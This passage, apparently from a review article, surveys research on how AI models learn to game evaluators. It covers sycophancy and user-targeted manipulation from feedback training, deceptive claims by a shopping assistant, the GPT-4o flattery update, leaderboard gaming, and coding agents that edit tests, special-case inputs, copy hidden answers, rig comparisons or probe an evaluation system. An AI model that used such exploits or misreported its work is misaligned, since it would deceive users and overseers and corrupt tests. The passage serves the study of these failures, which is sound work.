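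Later work with newer models supports the narrower reading. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters purely to change a simulated listener's beliefs. On one test set with a stubborn listener, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. Because the reward was persuasion itself, the experiment is limited evidence about rewards meant to track truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which is closer to ordinary practice, reports that evaluators' satisfaction and misleading language both rose after RLHF.

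The programming experiment is less contested. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense, unreadable code. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if these issues explained most of the effect. The reward was weak, but the original tests in MBPP are similarly weak.

However, this part of the study used no reward model or human ratings during training, so it is better evidence about training on limited tests than about RLHF in the usual sense. It also shows that programmers who had ten minutes and could run the code missed many of the errors that the tests missed, which purely automatic studies cannot show.

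In the critique's tests of the same newer model and prompts, accuracy was near chance without access to the story and above 70% with it. When judges can check the source, the model is rewarded for being right, and developers can often provide that access at modest cost. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They think it has already had this effect in products trained on users' reactions, which differ in important ways from the ratings of paid annotators.

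### Later tests with automatic judges

No published study appears to have repeated the human evaluation with a corrected set-up. The most similar later experiments use language models as judges, so they cannot show what people would miss, but they can test whether the effect depends on hiding the source.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models on school-level mathematics problems. Each judge lacked the reference answer but saw the whole problem and solution, so it could fail only through lack of skill. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers. The table gives results after 150 training steps for the larger of two small models, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

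| Source of the reward | Accuracy on new problems | Judge's approval of those answers | Judge's false positive rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Llama 3.2 judge, 3 billion | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% | 54% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |
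| Reference answer | 61% → 65% | not applicable | not applicable |

Approval rose with every judge, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the same training method raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on a larger test (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so this model could have learned to answer correctly more often. The control was less informative for the smaller, half-billion-parameter model, which made no detectable gain even when Wang rewarded correct answers.

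The errors that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted were ordinary. In one example, the model worked correctly through a word problem about three people's drawings, then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, and the judge accepted the answer. A person checking the sum would reject it, which is the main reason for caution in applying the result to human raters.

The judges that were best at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled least by the end. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the rank correlation was −0.69, with a wide interval of −0.94 to −0.14. Wang also trained without the usual penalty on drifting far from the starting model, which may have made the judges easier to exploit.

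These results weaken the idea that the effect occurs only when judges lack information, as they did in the reading experiment, where the stories were missing. A judge with all the relevant information can still reward convincing errors if they aren't good enough at using it.

Adding more judges may not help much. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers averaged the verdicts of four language models, hoping their weaknesses would differ. Training went more smoothly, but the model still learned patterns of reasoning that led to wrong solutions and that most of the judges accepted. Wen and colleagues' hypothesis requires that an exploit learned against one evaluator also work on another. Exploits evidently can transfer between language models, but the evidence that they transfer from a reward model to people still comes mostly from Wen and colleagues' own work.

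Making the judge stricter reduces errors but can also lead the model to withhold answers it knows. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examined judges that assessed factual answers without a reference. At the default threshold, the model learned between 7 and 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions because the judge had rewarded them. A much stricter threshold reduced this to about one, but the model then withheld an answer it knew on between 20 and 44 of every 100 new questions.

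## Models trained on users' reactions

Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators and paid them more for correct verdicts. By contrast, people who click thumbs-up in a chat window are rating answers to their own questions, so they have a stake in the answer and may be hoping for a particular one. They usually react at once, before acting on the advice, and seldom check it.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons for developers to train on these reactions anyway: users' ratings are free, satisfied users come back, and the ratings help a model adapt to individual tastes. But a model that adapts to individuals can also learn which tricks work on which users, because their messages contain clues about who they are. A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer,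 so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that ratings by the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophantic models than ratings by someone else. People with a false belief may put it into their question and then rate the answer by it, whereas an independent rater might not share the belief.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

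Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to other language models that played users and rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst, and repeated the process with the updated model.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
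|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking assistant | Apparent success (users rated error reports badly) | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user's good mood after doing it | To leave out the risks and encourage it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

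The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except some in which users asked for advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because their method included no deliberate search for new strategies and relied on the model producing higher-rated answers by chance. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same change.

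At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. This was particularly unrealistic for the therapy-style chats, since many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it almost exclusively to those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice.

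The model could identify the susceptible users because each prompt described the user's character. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the other users were independent. Williams and colleagues report that the targeting also occurred when the descriptions did not reveal gullibility.

An invented example shows how average ratings can hide this. Suppose ordinary users approve 80% of sound answers and 10% of harmful ones, while susceptible users approve 20% of sound answers and 90% of harmful ones. If 2% of users are susceptible, overall approval is about 79% for sound answers and 12% for harmful ones, so discrimination is 0.67 overall but −0.7 among susceptible users. A model that can tell the groups apart gets the best ratings by giving sound answers to ordinary users and harmful ones to susceptible users.

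Standard safety tests did not reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the differences disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible.

The main objection is that the researchers built the bad incentive into their simulated users. They acknowledge that their set-up for advice on harmful actions is unrealistic, and they ran no experiments with real users, partly for ethical reasons. They argue that the results still matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. That is plausible, but the model would also have to recognise those users. Real people may reveal less about themselves than a written character description does, and their ratings are probably less consistent.

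### Pleasing users and hiding errors

These experiments produced two different failures. In the therapy-style and political conversations, users could see what the model was doing and liked it. In the booking conversations, they gave good ratings because they could not see that the booking had failed. Only the booking assistant's false claims are deceptive inflation, in which the rater overestimates what happened. More information would correct a rating based on a hidden error, but it might not change the rating of a user who enjoys being agreed with.

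Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. It detected most of the harmful answers in the therapy-style and political conversations, where the behaviour was obvious, but the models being trained still learned to behave badly from the borderline conversations it let through.

In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this because each remark could pass for ordinary advice.

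Adding conventional safety data did little to prevent harmful behaviour in the therapy-style chats, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the models' benchmark scores, so developers who relied on those scores might wrongly conclude that they had fixed the problem.

The researchers also had one of the therapy models write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though it had never been trained on written reasoning. This is weak evidence of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But it suggests that a reviewer who read the reasoning might find a caring explanation for bad advice.

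### Ratings before and after the outcome

A shopper who rates an assistant before receiving the product is partly rating a prediction about the product. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards the assistant for overly optimistic predictions, and they tested the idea in a simulated shop. The user needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which of three products had it. The assistant could see the full list of features, but the list sometimes did not specify the one the user needed.

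The researchers scored the user's actual outcome as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing;
- −1 for buying a product without the required feature;
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, for buying a suitable one.

A user who pays $1,000 when a suitable television is available for $500 therefore scores 0.5.

Liang and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 10,000 comparisons, using a larger Llama model in place of the human evaluator. In one version, the evaluator judged the assistant right after the conversation. In the other, called hindsight simulation, it first learned how the purchase had turned out. With immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose during training while the actual outcome fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. Satisfaction and the actual outcome both improved with hindsight simulation.

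They then tested two of the finished models on 200 people, ten per model in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
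| Participants' immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The participants rated the two assistants almost equally at first, although one served them much worse. For the model trained on immediate ratings, the researchers found no significant correlation between people's first rating and their actual outcome (p = 0.47), though a sample of this size could miss a weak correlation. The result is still close to an evaluation crossover for this task, with real people as the evaluators. Unlike in many harder tasks, the remedy was simple, because the same people gave much more informative ratings once they knew what they had bought.

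The study has two main limits. Real people judged the assistants only after training, and the replies they saw were written in advance. Purchases in the shop are also unusually easy to judge in hindsight, because one fact determines whether a purchase was good. Users who ask for career advice may wait years for the outcome and still not know whether the advice caused it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations would need a more elaborate simulation.

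Liang and colleagues also tested whether training on immediate ratings made the model worse at other tasks. The average score on a set of hallucination tests barely changed after this training (0.44 to 0.43) but rose to 0.50 after hindsight training. This suggests that immediate ratings did limited harm outside the shop task.

### Claims about features that don't exist

*Machine Bullshit* used the models from the RLHS study to examine what the shopping assistant said about the cheapest product, so "RLHF" here means training on simulated ratings. The researchers created three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. In one, the assistant's information showed that the product had the desired feature. In another, it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the third, it didn't indicate either.

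| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was 76 percentage points more likely to claim a feature that was present than one that was absent. After training, the difference was 30 points, so a shopper could still learn something from a "yes", but much less than before. False or unsupported claims increased somewhat more when the information was missing than when it was unfavourable, a statistically significant difference.

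The researchers then asked whether the assistant had become confused about the facts. They put the same points to it as multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities of its answers as an estimate of its beliefs. Its claims had become less closely related to these estimates, while the estimates themselves had changed much less. To measure this, the researchers used a "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth:

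Index = 1 − |correlation between estimated belief and claim|

The index is near 0 if an assistant always states what it believes or always states the opposite, and near 1 if its claims have little to do with its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355).

The users could not see the missing features, so the assistant was in effect hiding errors. But this result points to a fairly simple explanation. The simulated ratings rewarded saying "yes" to nearly everything, which would produce the same pattern without any strategy for choosing which facts to hide.

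The paper also classified misleading language, including paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Fact-checking can miss paltering because the statements are true. Paltering became more common in the shop, and after training it was associated with a larger loss to the buyer (0.89 on the outcome scale, compared with 0.49 before). These classifications are less reliable than the counts of false claims, because another language model made them and people who labelled the same kinds of text agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. Across a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four types of misleading language increased by 8 to 10%, compared with 27 to 58% in the shop.

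### Why reward models favour agreement

Sycophancy is the best-documented way that models please users at the expense of truth. Shapira and colleagues report that *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Training on such preferences therefore tends to reward agreement. It remained unclear how much of the sycophancy in finished models came from this training and how much they had already learned from human writing.

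In 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user either stated a mistaken belief or challenged an initial answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

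The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-n sampling. As n grew, sycophancy became more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a language model more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority. A model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before.

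In principle, developers can offset this by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of each answer that agrees with a false belief. In the earlier notation, where s is the strength of optimisation and m is a group's average of e^(s × reward), the penalty multiplies m for agreeing answers by e^(−sλ). Agreement stops increasing when the two averages are equal, so the smallest sufficient penalty is

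λ = (1/s) log(m_agree / m_correct)

If m_agree is the smaller of the two, no penalty is necessary. If m_agree is twice as large as the other and s is 2, the penalty is about 0.35. Agreement is hard to detect, because a model can endorse a belief through selective framing without saying "you're right". Training against an unreliable detector could teach the model to agree in this less obvious way. Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it.

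These measurements cover open reward models and questions with known answers, so they do not measure how often assistants in use today are sycophantic. The best-documented case in a deployed product involves an update to ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring an earlier version the next day.

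OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. An earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

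Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who received it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call" and said that it would let such concerns block future releases, even when the numbers looked good.

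For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymously. Four employees said that users in the A/B tests preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going.

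The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, people inside the company noticed something that its measurements did not show.

The episode is good evidence that users' immediate approval can mislead a company about a finished model. It is less direct evidence that training on that approval caused the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded that the cause was too much weight on conversations users had liked, which fits the experiments. But in its published account, OpenAI names several possible causes and does not describe a version trained without the new reward. The April reward also cannot explain sycophancy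 in the March version that OpenAI restored, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, had grouped with the April update as too sycophantic.

The complaints after the release do not prove that most users disliked the model, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's most vocal users. People may also enjoy a single flattering answer in a test but tire of flattery after a few days. The model failed mainly by trying to please users with excessive praise, which anyone could recognise without expert knowledge.

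Some users were much more vulnerable than others. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. After releasing a less validating model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures make it harder to dismiss a small susceptible minority as unrealistic, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT had learned to target vulnerable people the way the simulated therapy model had.

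GPT-5 also showed how hard it can be to give up users' approval. Some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff in a message that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### What crowd rankings reward

Developers also compete for users' approval on public rankings. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), the source of the comparisons Wen and colleagues used for their general reward model, scores models by users' votes between unnamed models. Voters may know the answer or check it, but they don't have to.

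The organisers have studied the influence of style themselves. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the statistical model that produces the scores:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + effect of style differences

They measured differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, they divided the difference between the two answers by their combined length, so 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

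This is strong evidence that style and votes are related, but it doesn't show how many voters chose a worse answer because it looked better. Li and colleagues point out that longer answers can also be better. A step-by-step explanation of a hard problem is often more useful than a bare answer, and the adjustment may wrongly treat some of that benefit as style.

At least one developer adapted a model to the voters' preferences. In April 2025, an "experimental" version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the ranking. In a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), the organisers said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the version's head-to-head results, added the publicly released version to the ranking and changed their rules.

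*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a less visible method, in which some companies privately tested several versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the version they chose to release. One company privately tested 27 versions. If scores contain random error, the highest of many is probably partly due to luck. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the expected top score by about 100 points.

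Arena replied, fairly, that the figure came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores varied. On average, the highest of ten values from a normal distribution is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It also said that any developer could test several versions if the site had capacity. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

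New votes remove the advantage of luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version that voters like best. Arena regards that as a benefit, because private testing helps developers find their best model. Willison had objected to Arena's first response, arguing that such testing encourages companies to game the ranking. Who is right depends on how well the votes reflect quality. Choosing the most popular of 27 versions is a form of best-of-n sampling, with voters in place of a reward model. If voters favour long, confident answers for reasons unrelated to quality, the winning version will tend to give longer, more confident answers, and further votes from similar people will confirm its lead.

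*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions. This goes beyond the evidence, since answers are often persuasive because they are good. To separate persuasiveness from quality, researchers would need to compare votes with independent checks of the answers. Surge AI says it reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. But the company sells human evaluations of AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are unreliable.

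## How often coding agents tamper with tests

A unit test is a human judgement written down in advance, which a computer then applies to every program. Developers use these tests to reward coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands. An agent that passes without doing the task has therefore exploited a gap in human evaluation, but nobody is there to revise the judgement when the test runs. A person who reads the code might catch what the test missed. Frequent tampering would therefore show that the tests are weak evaluators as used, but not how weak human reviewers are.

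Most of the evidence comes from models that have finished training and earn no reward for passing the researchers' tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, treats cheating on its evaluations as a sign of what a model learned in training, because the evaluation tasks are probably similar to the training tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). This inference is reasonable, but it cannot show which training tasks taught the behaviour.

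### Ways to pass without doing the task

Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a function that checks whether a number is prime, and one of the tests wrongly expects the answer "not prime" for 7. A correct function will fail. The agent could report the mistake, or it could pass in other ways:

- editing the tests, for example by deleting the check on 7;
- special-casing the input, by adding a line that answers "not prime" for 7 and leaving the rest of the function correct;
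- reading hidden answers, by finding the file where the grader keeps the expected outputs and copying them;
- interfering with the scoring, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a case in which a test for the web framework Django required one value to equal two different strings. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object that counts as equal to any string. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a function count its own calls so that it could return a different answer the second time.

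METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. o3's code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the grader needed for accurate timing, so the routine appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Ordinary tests often make it hard to tell a clever solution from a trick. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by making the tests contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" variant, they changed one expected value, so a test that had required f(2) to equal 4 might now require 5. In the "conflicting" variant, they kept the original test and added the altered one, so the same call had to return both 4 and 5. They told agents to follow the written specification, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and never to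 edit the tests, so any pass is a cheat, whatever the agent intended.

The researchers used a language model to alter the tests for 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and for 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs or extends a real open-source project. For SWE-bench, they kept only the cases where both the project's accepted fix and the untouched code failed the new tests. They could not run this check on the contest problems because they had no reference solutions for them.

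GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, o3 passed 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. GPT-4.1 cheated so rarely on those tasks that the researchers had only 13 successful cheats to classify.

More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. But these rates count only successful cheating, so they depend on skill as well as willingness to cheat. Models also cheated more when the impossible task was based on an easy one. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a project to get around the project's tests.

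GPT-5 and o3 cheated in a variety of ways, while the Claude models and the open model Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats on the conflicting tasks.

### How much depends on the set-up

These rates depend on the wording of the instructions and on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results. Zhong and colleagues showed this by varying both. All the figures below are for conflicting tests.

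| Change to the set-up | Tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | GPT-5: 92% → 1%; o3: over 85% → 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5: 66% → 54%; Claude Opus 4.1: 55% → 50% |
| Option to stop and flag the task | SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% → 9%; o3: 49% → 12% |
| Several attempts instead of one | SWE-bench | Average of all models: 33% → 38% |

The loosest prompt told agents to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. No program could do both, so an agent that passed the tests had arguably just picked one of two incompatible instructions. This ambiguity probably explains most of GPT-5's cheating on the contest problems, since the cheating nearly disappeared once the prompt said to stop at a faulty test. It explains much less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the conflicting tasks under a similarly strict prompt.

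In the one-off tasks, an agent could also mistake the single altered test for a real requirement, since a request to change a large project may be vague about details. An agent can't make that mistake with conflicting tests, because no consistent requirement fits both. GPT-5's lower pass rate on the conflicting tasks may mean that some of its one-off passes were honest mistakes, or only that contradictory tests are harder to get around.

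Hiding the tests from the agents cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, which was the Claude models' main way of cheating, but it did not prevent special-casing or rigged comparisons. On SWE-bench, a scaffold with more tools made models more successful at the original tasks but also more likely to cheat.

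Adding one sentence to a model's instructions sometimes makes a large difference to how often it cheats. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the impossible contest problems to three newer Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off problems, compared with 5 of 90 for Opus 5.5 and 2 of 60 for Haiku 5.5. The models cheated only by adding a special case, and none passed a conflicting problem, where a single special case is not enough. Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and reran it on the same 60 one-off problems.

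| Sentence added to the instructions | Cheats on 60 problems |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Sonnet solved 28 or 29 of 30 unaltered problems both with and without these sentences, though a sample of 30 can rule out only a large drop in performance. The plain instruction worked best even though it mentioned no observer, so the model may not be cheating less because it expects someone to catch it. The sentences may simply make clear what the user wants, and Ghosh's data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

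Agents also cheat less when they have another way to deal with a broken task. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested eight recent models on nine contest problems whose checkers were faulty by accident. The agents hacked the tests in 23.6% of runs. A tool for reporting defects reduced this to 15.0%, a written policy against hacking to 9.7%, and the two together to 5.3%, with no detectable loss in correct solutions. The remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. A one-line warning in the prompt reduced the rate only to 16.9%.

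The 23.6% is not typical of current models, because Gomez had screened out six others that hacked in fewer than 8% of runs. She also counted any edit to a test file as hacking, even if the program was correct. The tests were defective, so some of those edits may have been sensible repairs. Still, an agent that changes its own test without telling the user deprives them of the chance to decide.

A model has no single rate of cheating, because the rate depends on the prompts and permissions it is given. Comparisons within one set-up are still informative, and several show models cheating even after the researcher has clearly forbidden it. It is hard to estimate what happens in training, because developers choose the prompts and permissions and outsiders usually cannot see them.

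### Cheating when an honest solution exists

Most programming tasks are possible, and a sceptic could say that impossible ones practically invite cheating. Gomez found some support for this, as hacking rates were close to zero on nine comparison problems with sound checkers.

But people also set impossible tasks by accident. One of the unaltered problems in Ghosh's experiment had a test that contradicted its own description, and three agents fitted their code to the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a more serious case in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Its staff had accidentally made a cybersecurity exercise impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. The model being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert, but it failed to get in.

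Agents sometimes cheat from the start rather than as a last resort. In Ghosh's main study, 16 of the 55 cheats appeared in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any tests. Agents that cheated did not have longer runs of failed tests beforehand than honest agents.

Reward hacking also occurs on tasks with honest solutions. In 2025, METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of harder problems in AI research engineering, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggested that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and used different scaffolds.

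METR tested o3 on one RE-Bench task with four different added instructions, running it 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and the model still planned to cheat in most runs. METR had also paid people to attempt its tasks, with a bonus for high scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. But METR noted that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

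*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made a larger comparison using tasks that agents could complete honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program, in an environment that also contained shortcuts. Among 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. These rates are far below those on impossible tasks, but they are not negligible.

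Some of the exploits Thaman reports are clearer than others. In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model. R1-Zero read the script that would check its work, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file along with invented results. In another run, o3 had to extract certain entries from a large log, and it copied the answers from a folder of grading data it found beside the log. This case is less clear because the instructions did not forbid using the folder, and a contractor who found it might have assumed it was there to be used.

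Thaman then made the tasks harder to solve honestly without changing the shortcuts. The exploit rate rose for every model, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's increase is too small to be significant by itself, but the pattern across all 13 models is significant. In chains of linked tasks, exploits became much more common at the fifth step. Agents could check their own work on the earlier steps, but the grader judged the fifth on data they could not see.

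Fairly simple precautions cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task success rate stayed at about 83%. Thaman protected the grading files, restricted what agents could read and made the checks stricter. These defences targeted known exploits, and Thaman expects them to become less effective as models find subtler ones.

### Whether training increases the cheating

R1-Zero shares its architecture and pretraining with another model Thaman tested, DeepSeek-V3, which had an exploit rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek post-trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The difference in exploit rates is large, but reinforcement learning may not account for all of it because the models' post-training was entirely different.

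*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The comparison used eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one setting, an agent had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The checking script tested only whether each summary had the right format, so an agent that invented a summary for the empty file passed.

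The exploit rate rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of two models trained by reinforcement learning. On average, rates rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the training's heavy reliance on mathematics and code.

Some of the increase reflects greater ability. Before reasoning training, several models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cannot tell whether training had rewarded exploits or whether a general habit of reasoning towards a goal was enough to cause the increase. They acknowledge that some tasks may have been ambiguous, but argue that in most settings at least one model rarely cheated, so the intended behaviour could be recognised.

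In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that this figure is a minimum and covers runs that had appeared successful on tasks that take people many hours.

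This figure is a share of apparent successes, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.7% for o3, which is a share of all runs, including failures. If half of the runs on the long tasks had appeared to succeed, for example, the same cheating would amount to 8% of all runs. The share of successes is more useful to anyone relying on the tests because it measures how often a pass is false, which was about one time in six on those tasks.

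### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, cheating made one of METR's main measurements unusable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the tests consist of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats.

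OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model that METR had tested on the same scaffold. In some intermediate submissions, it included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored runs with detected cheating.

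| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | not given |

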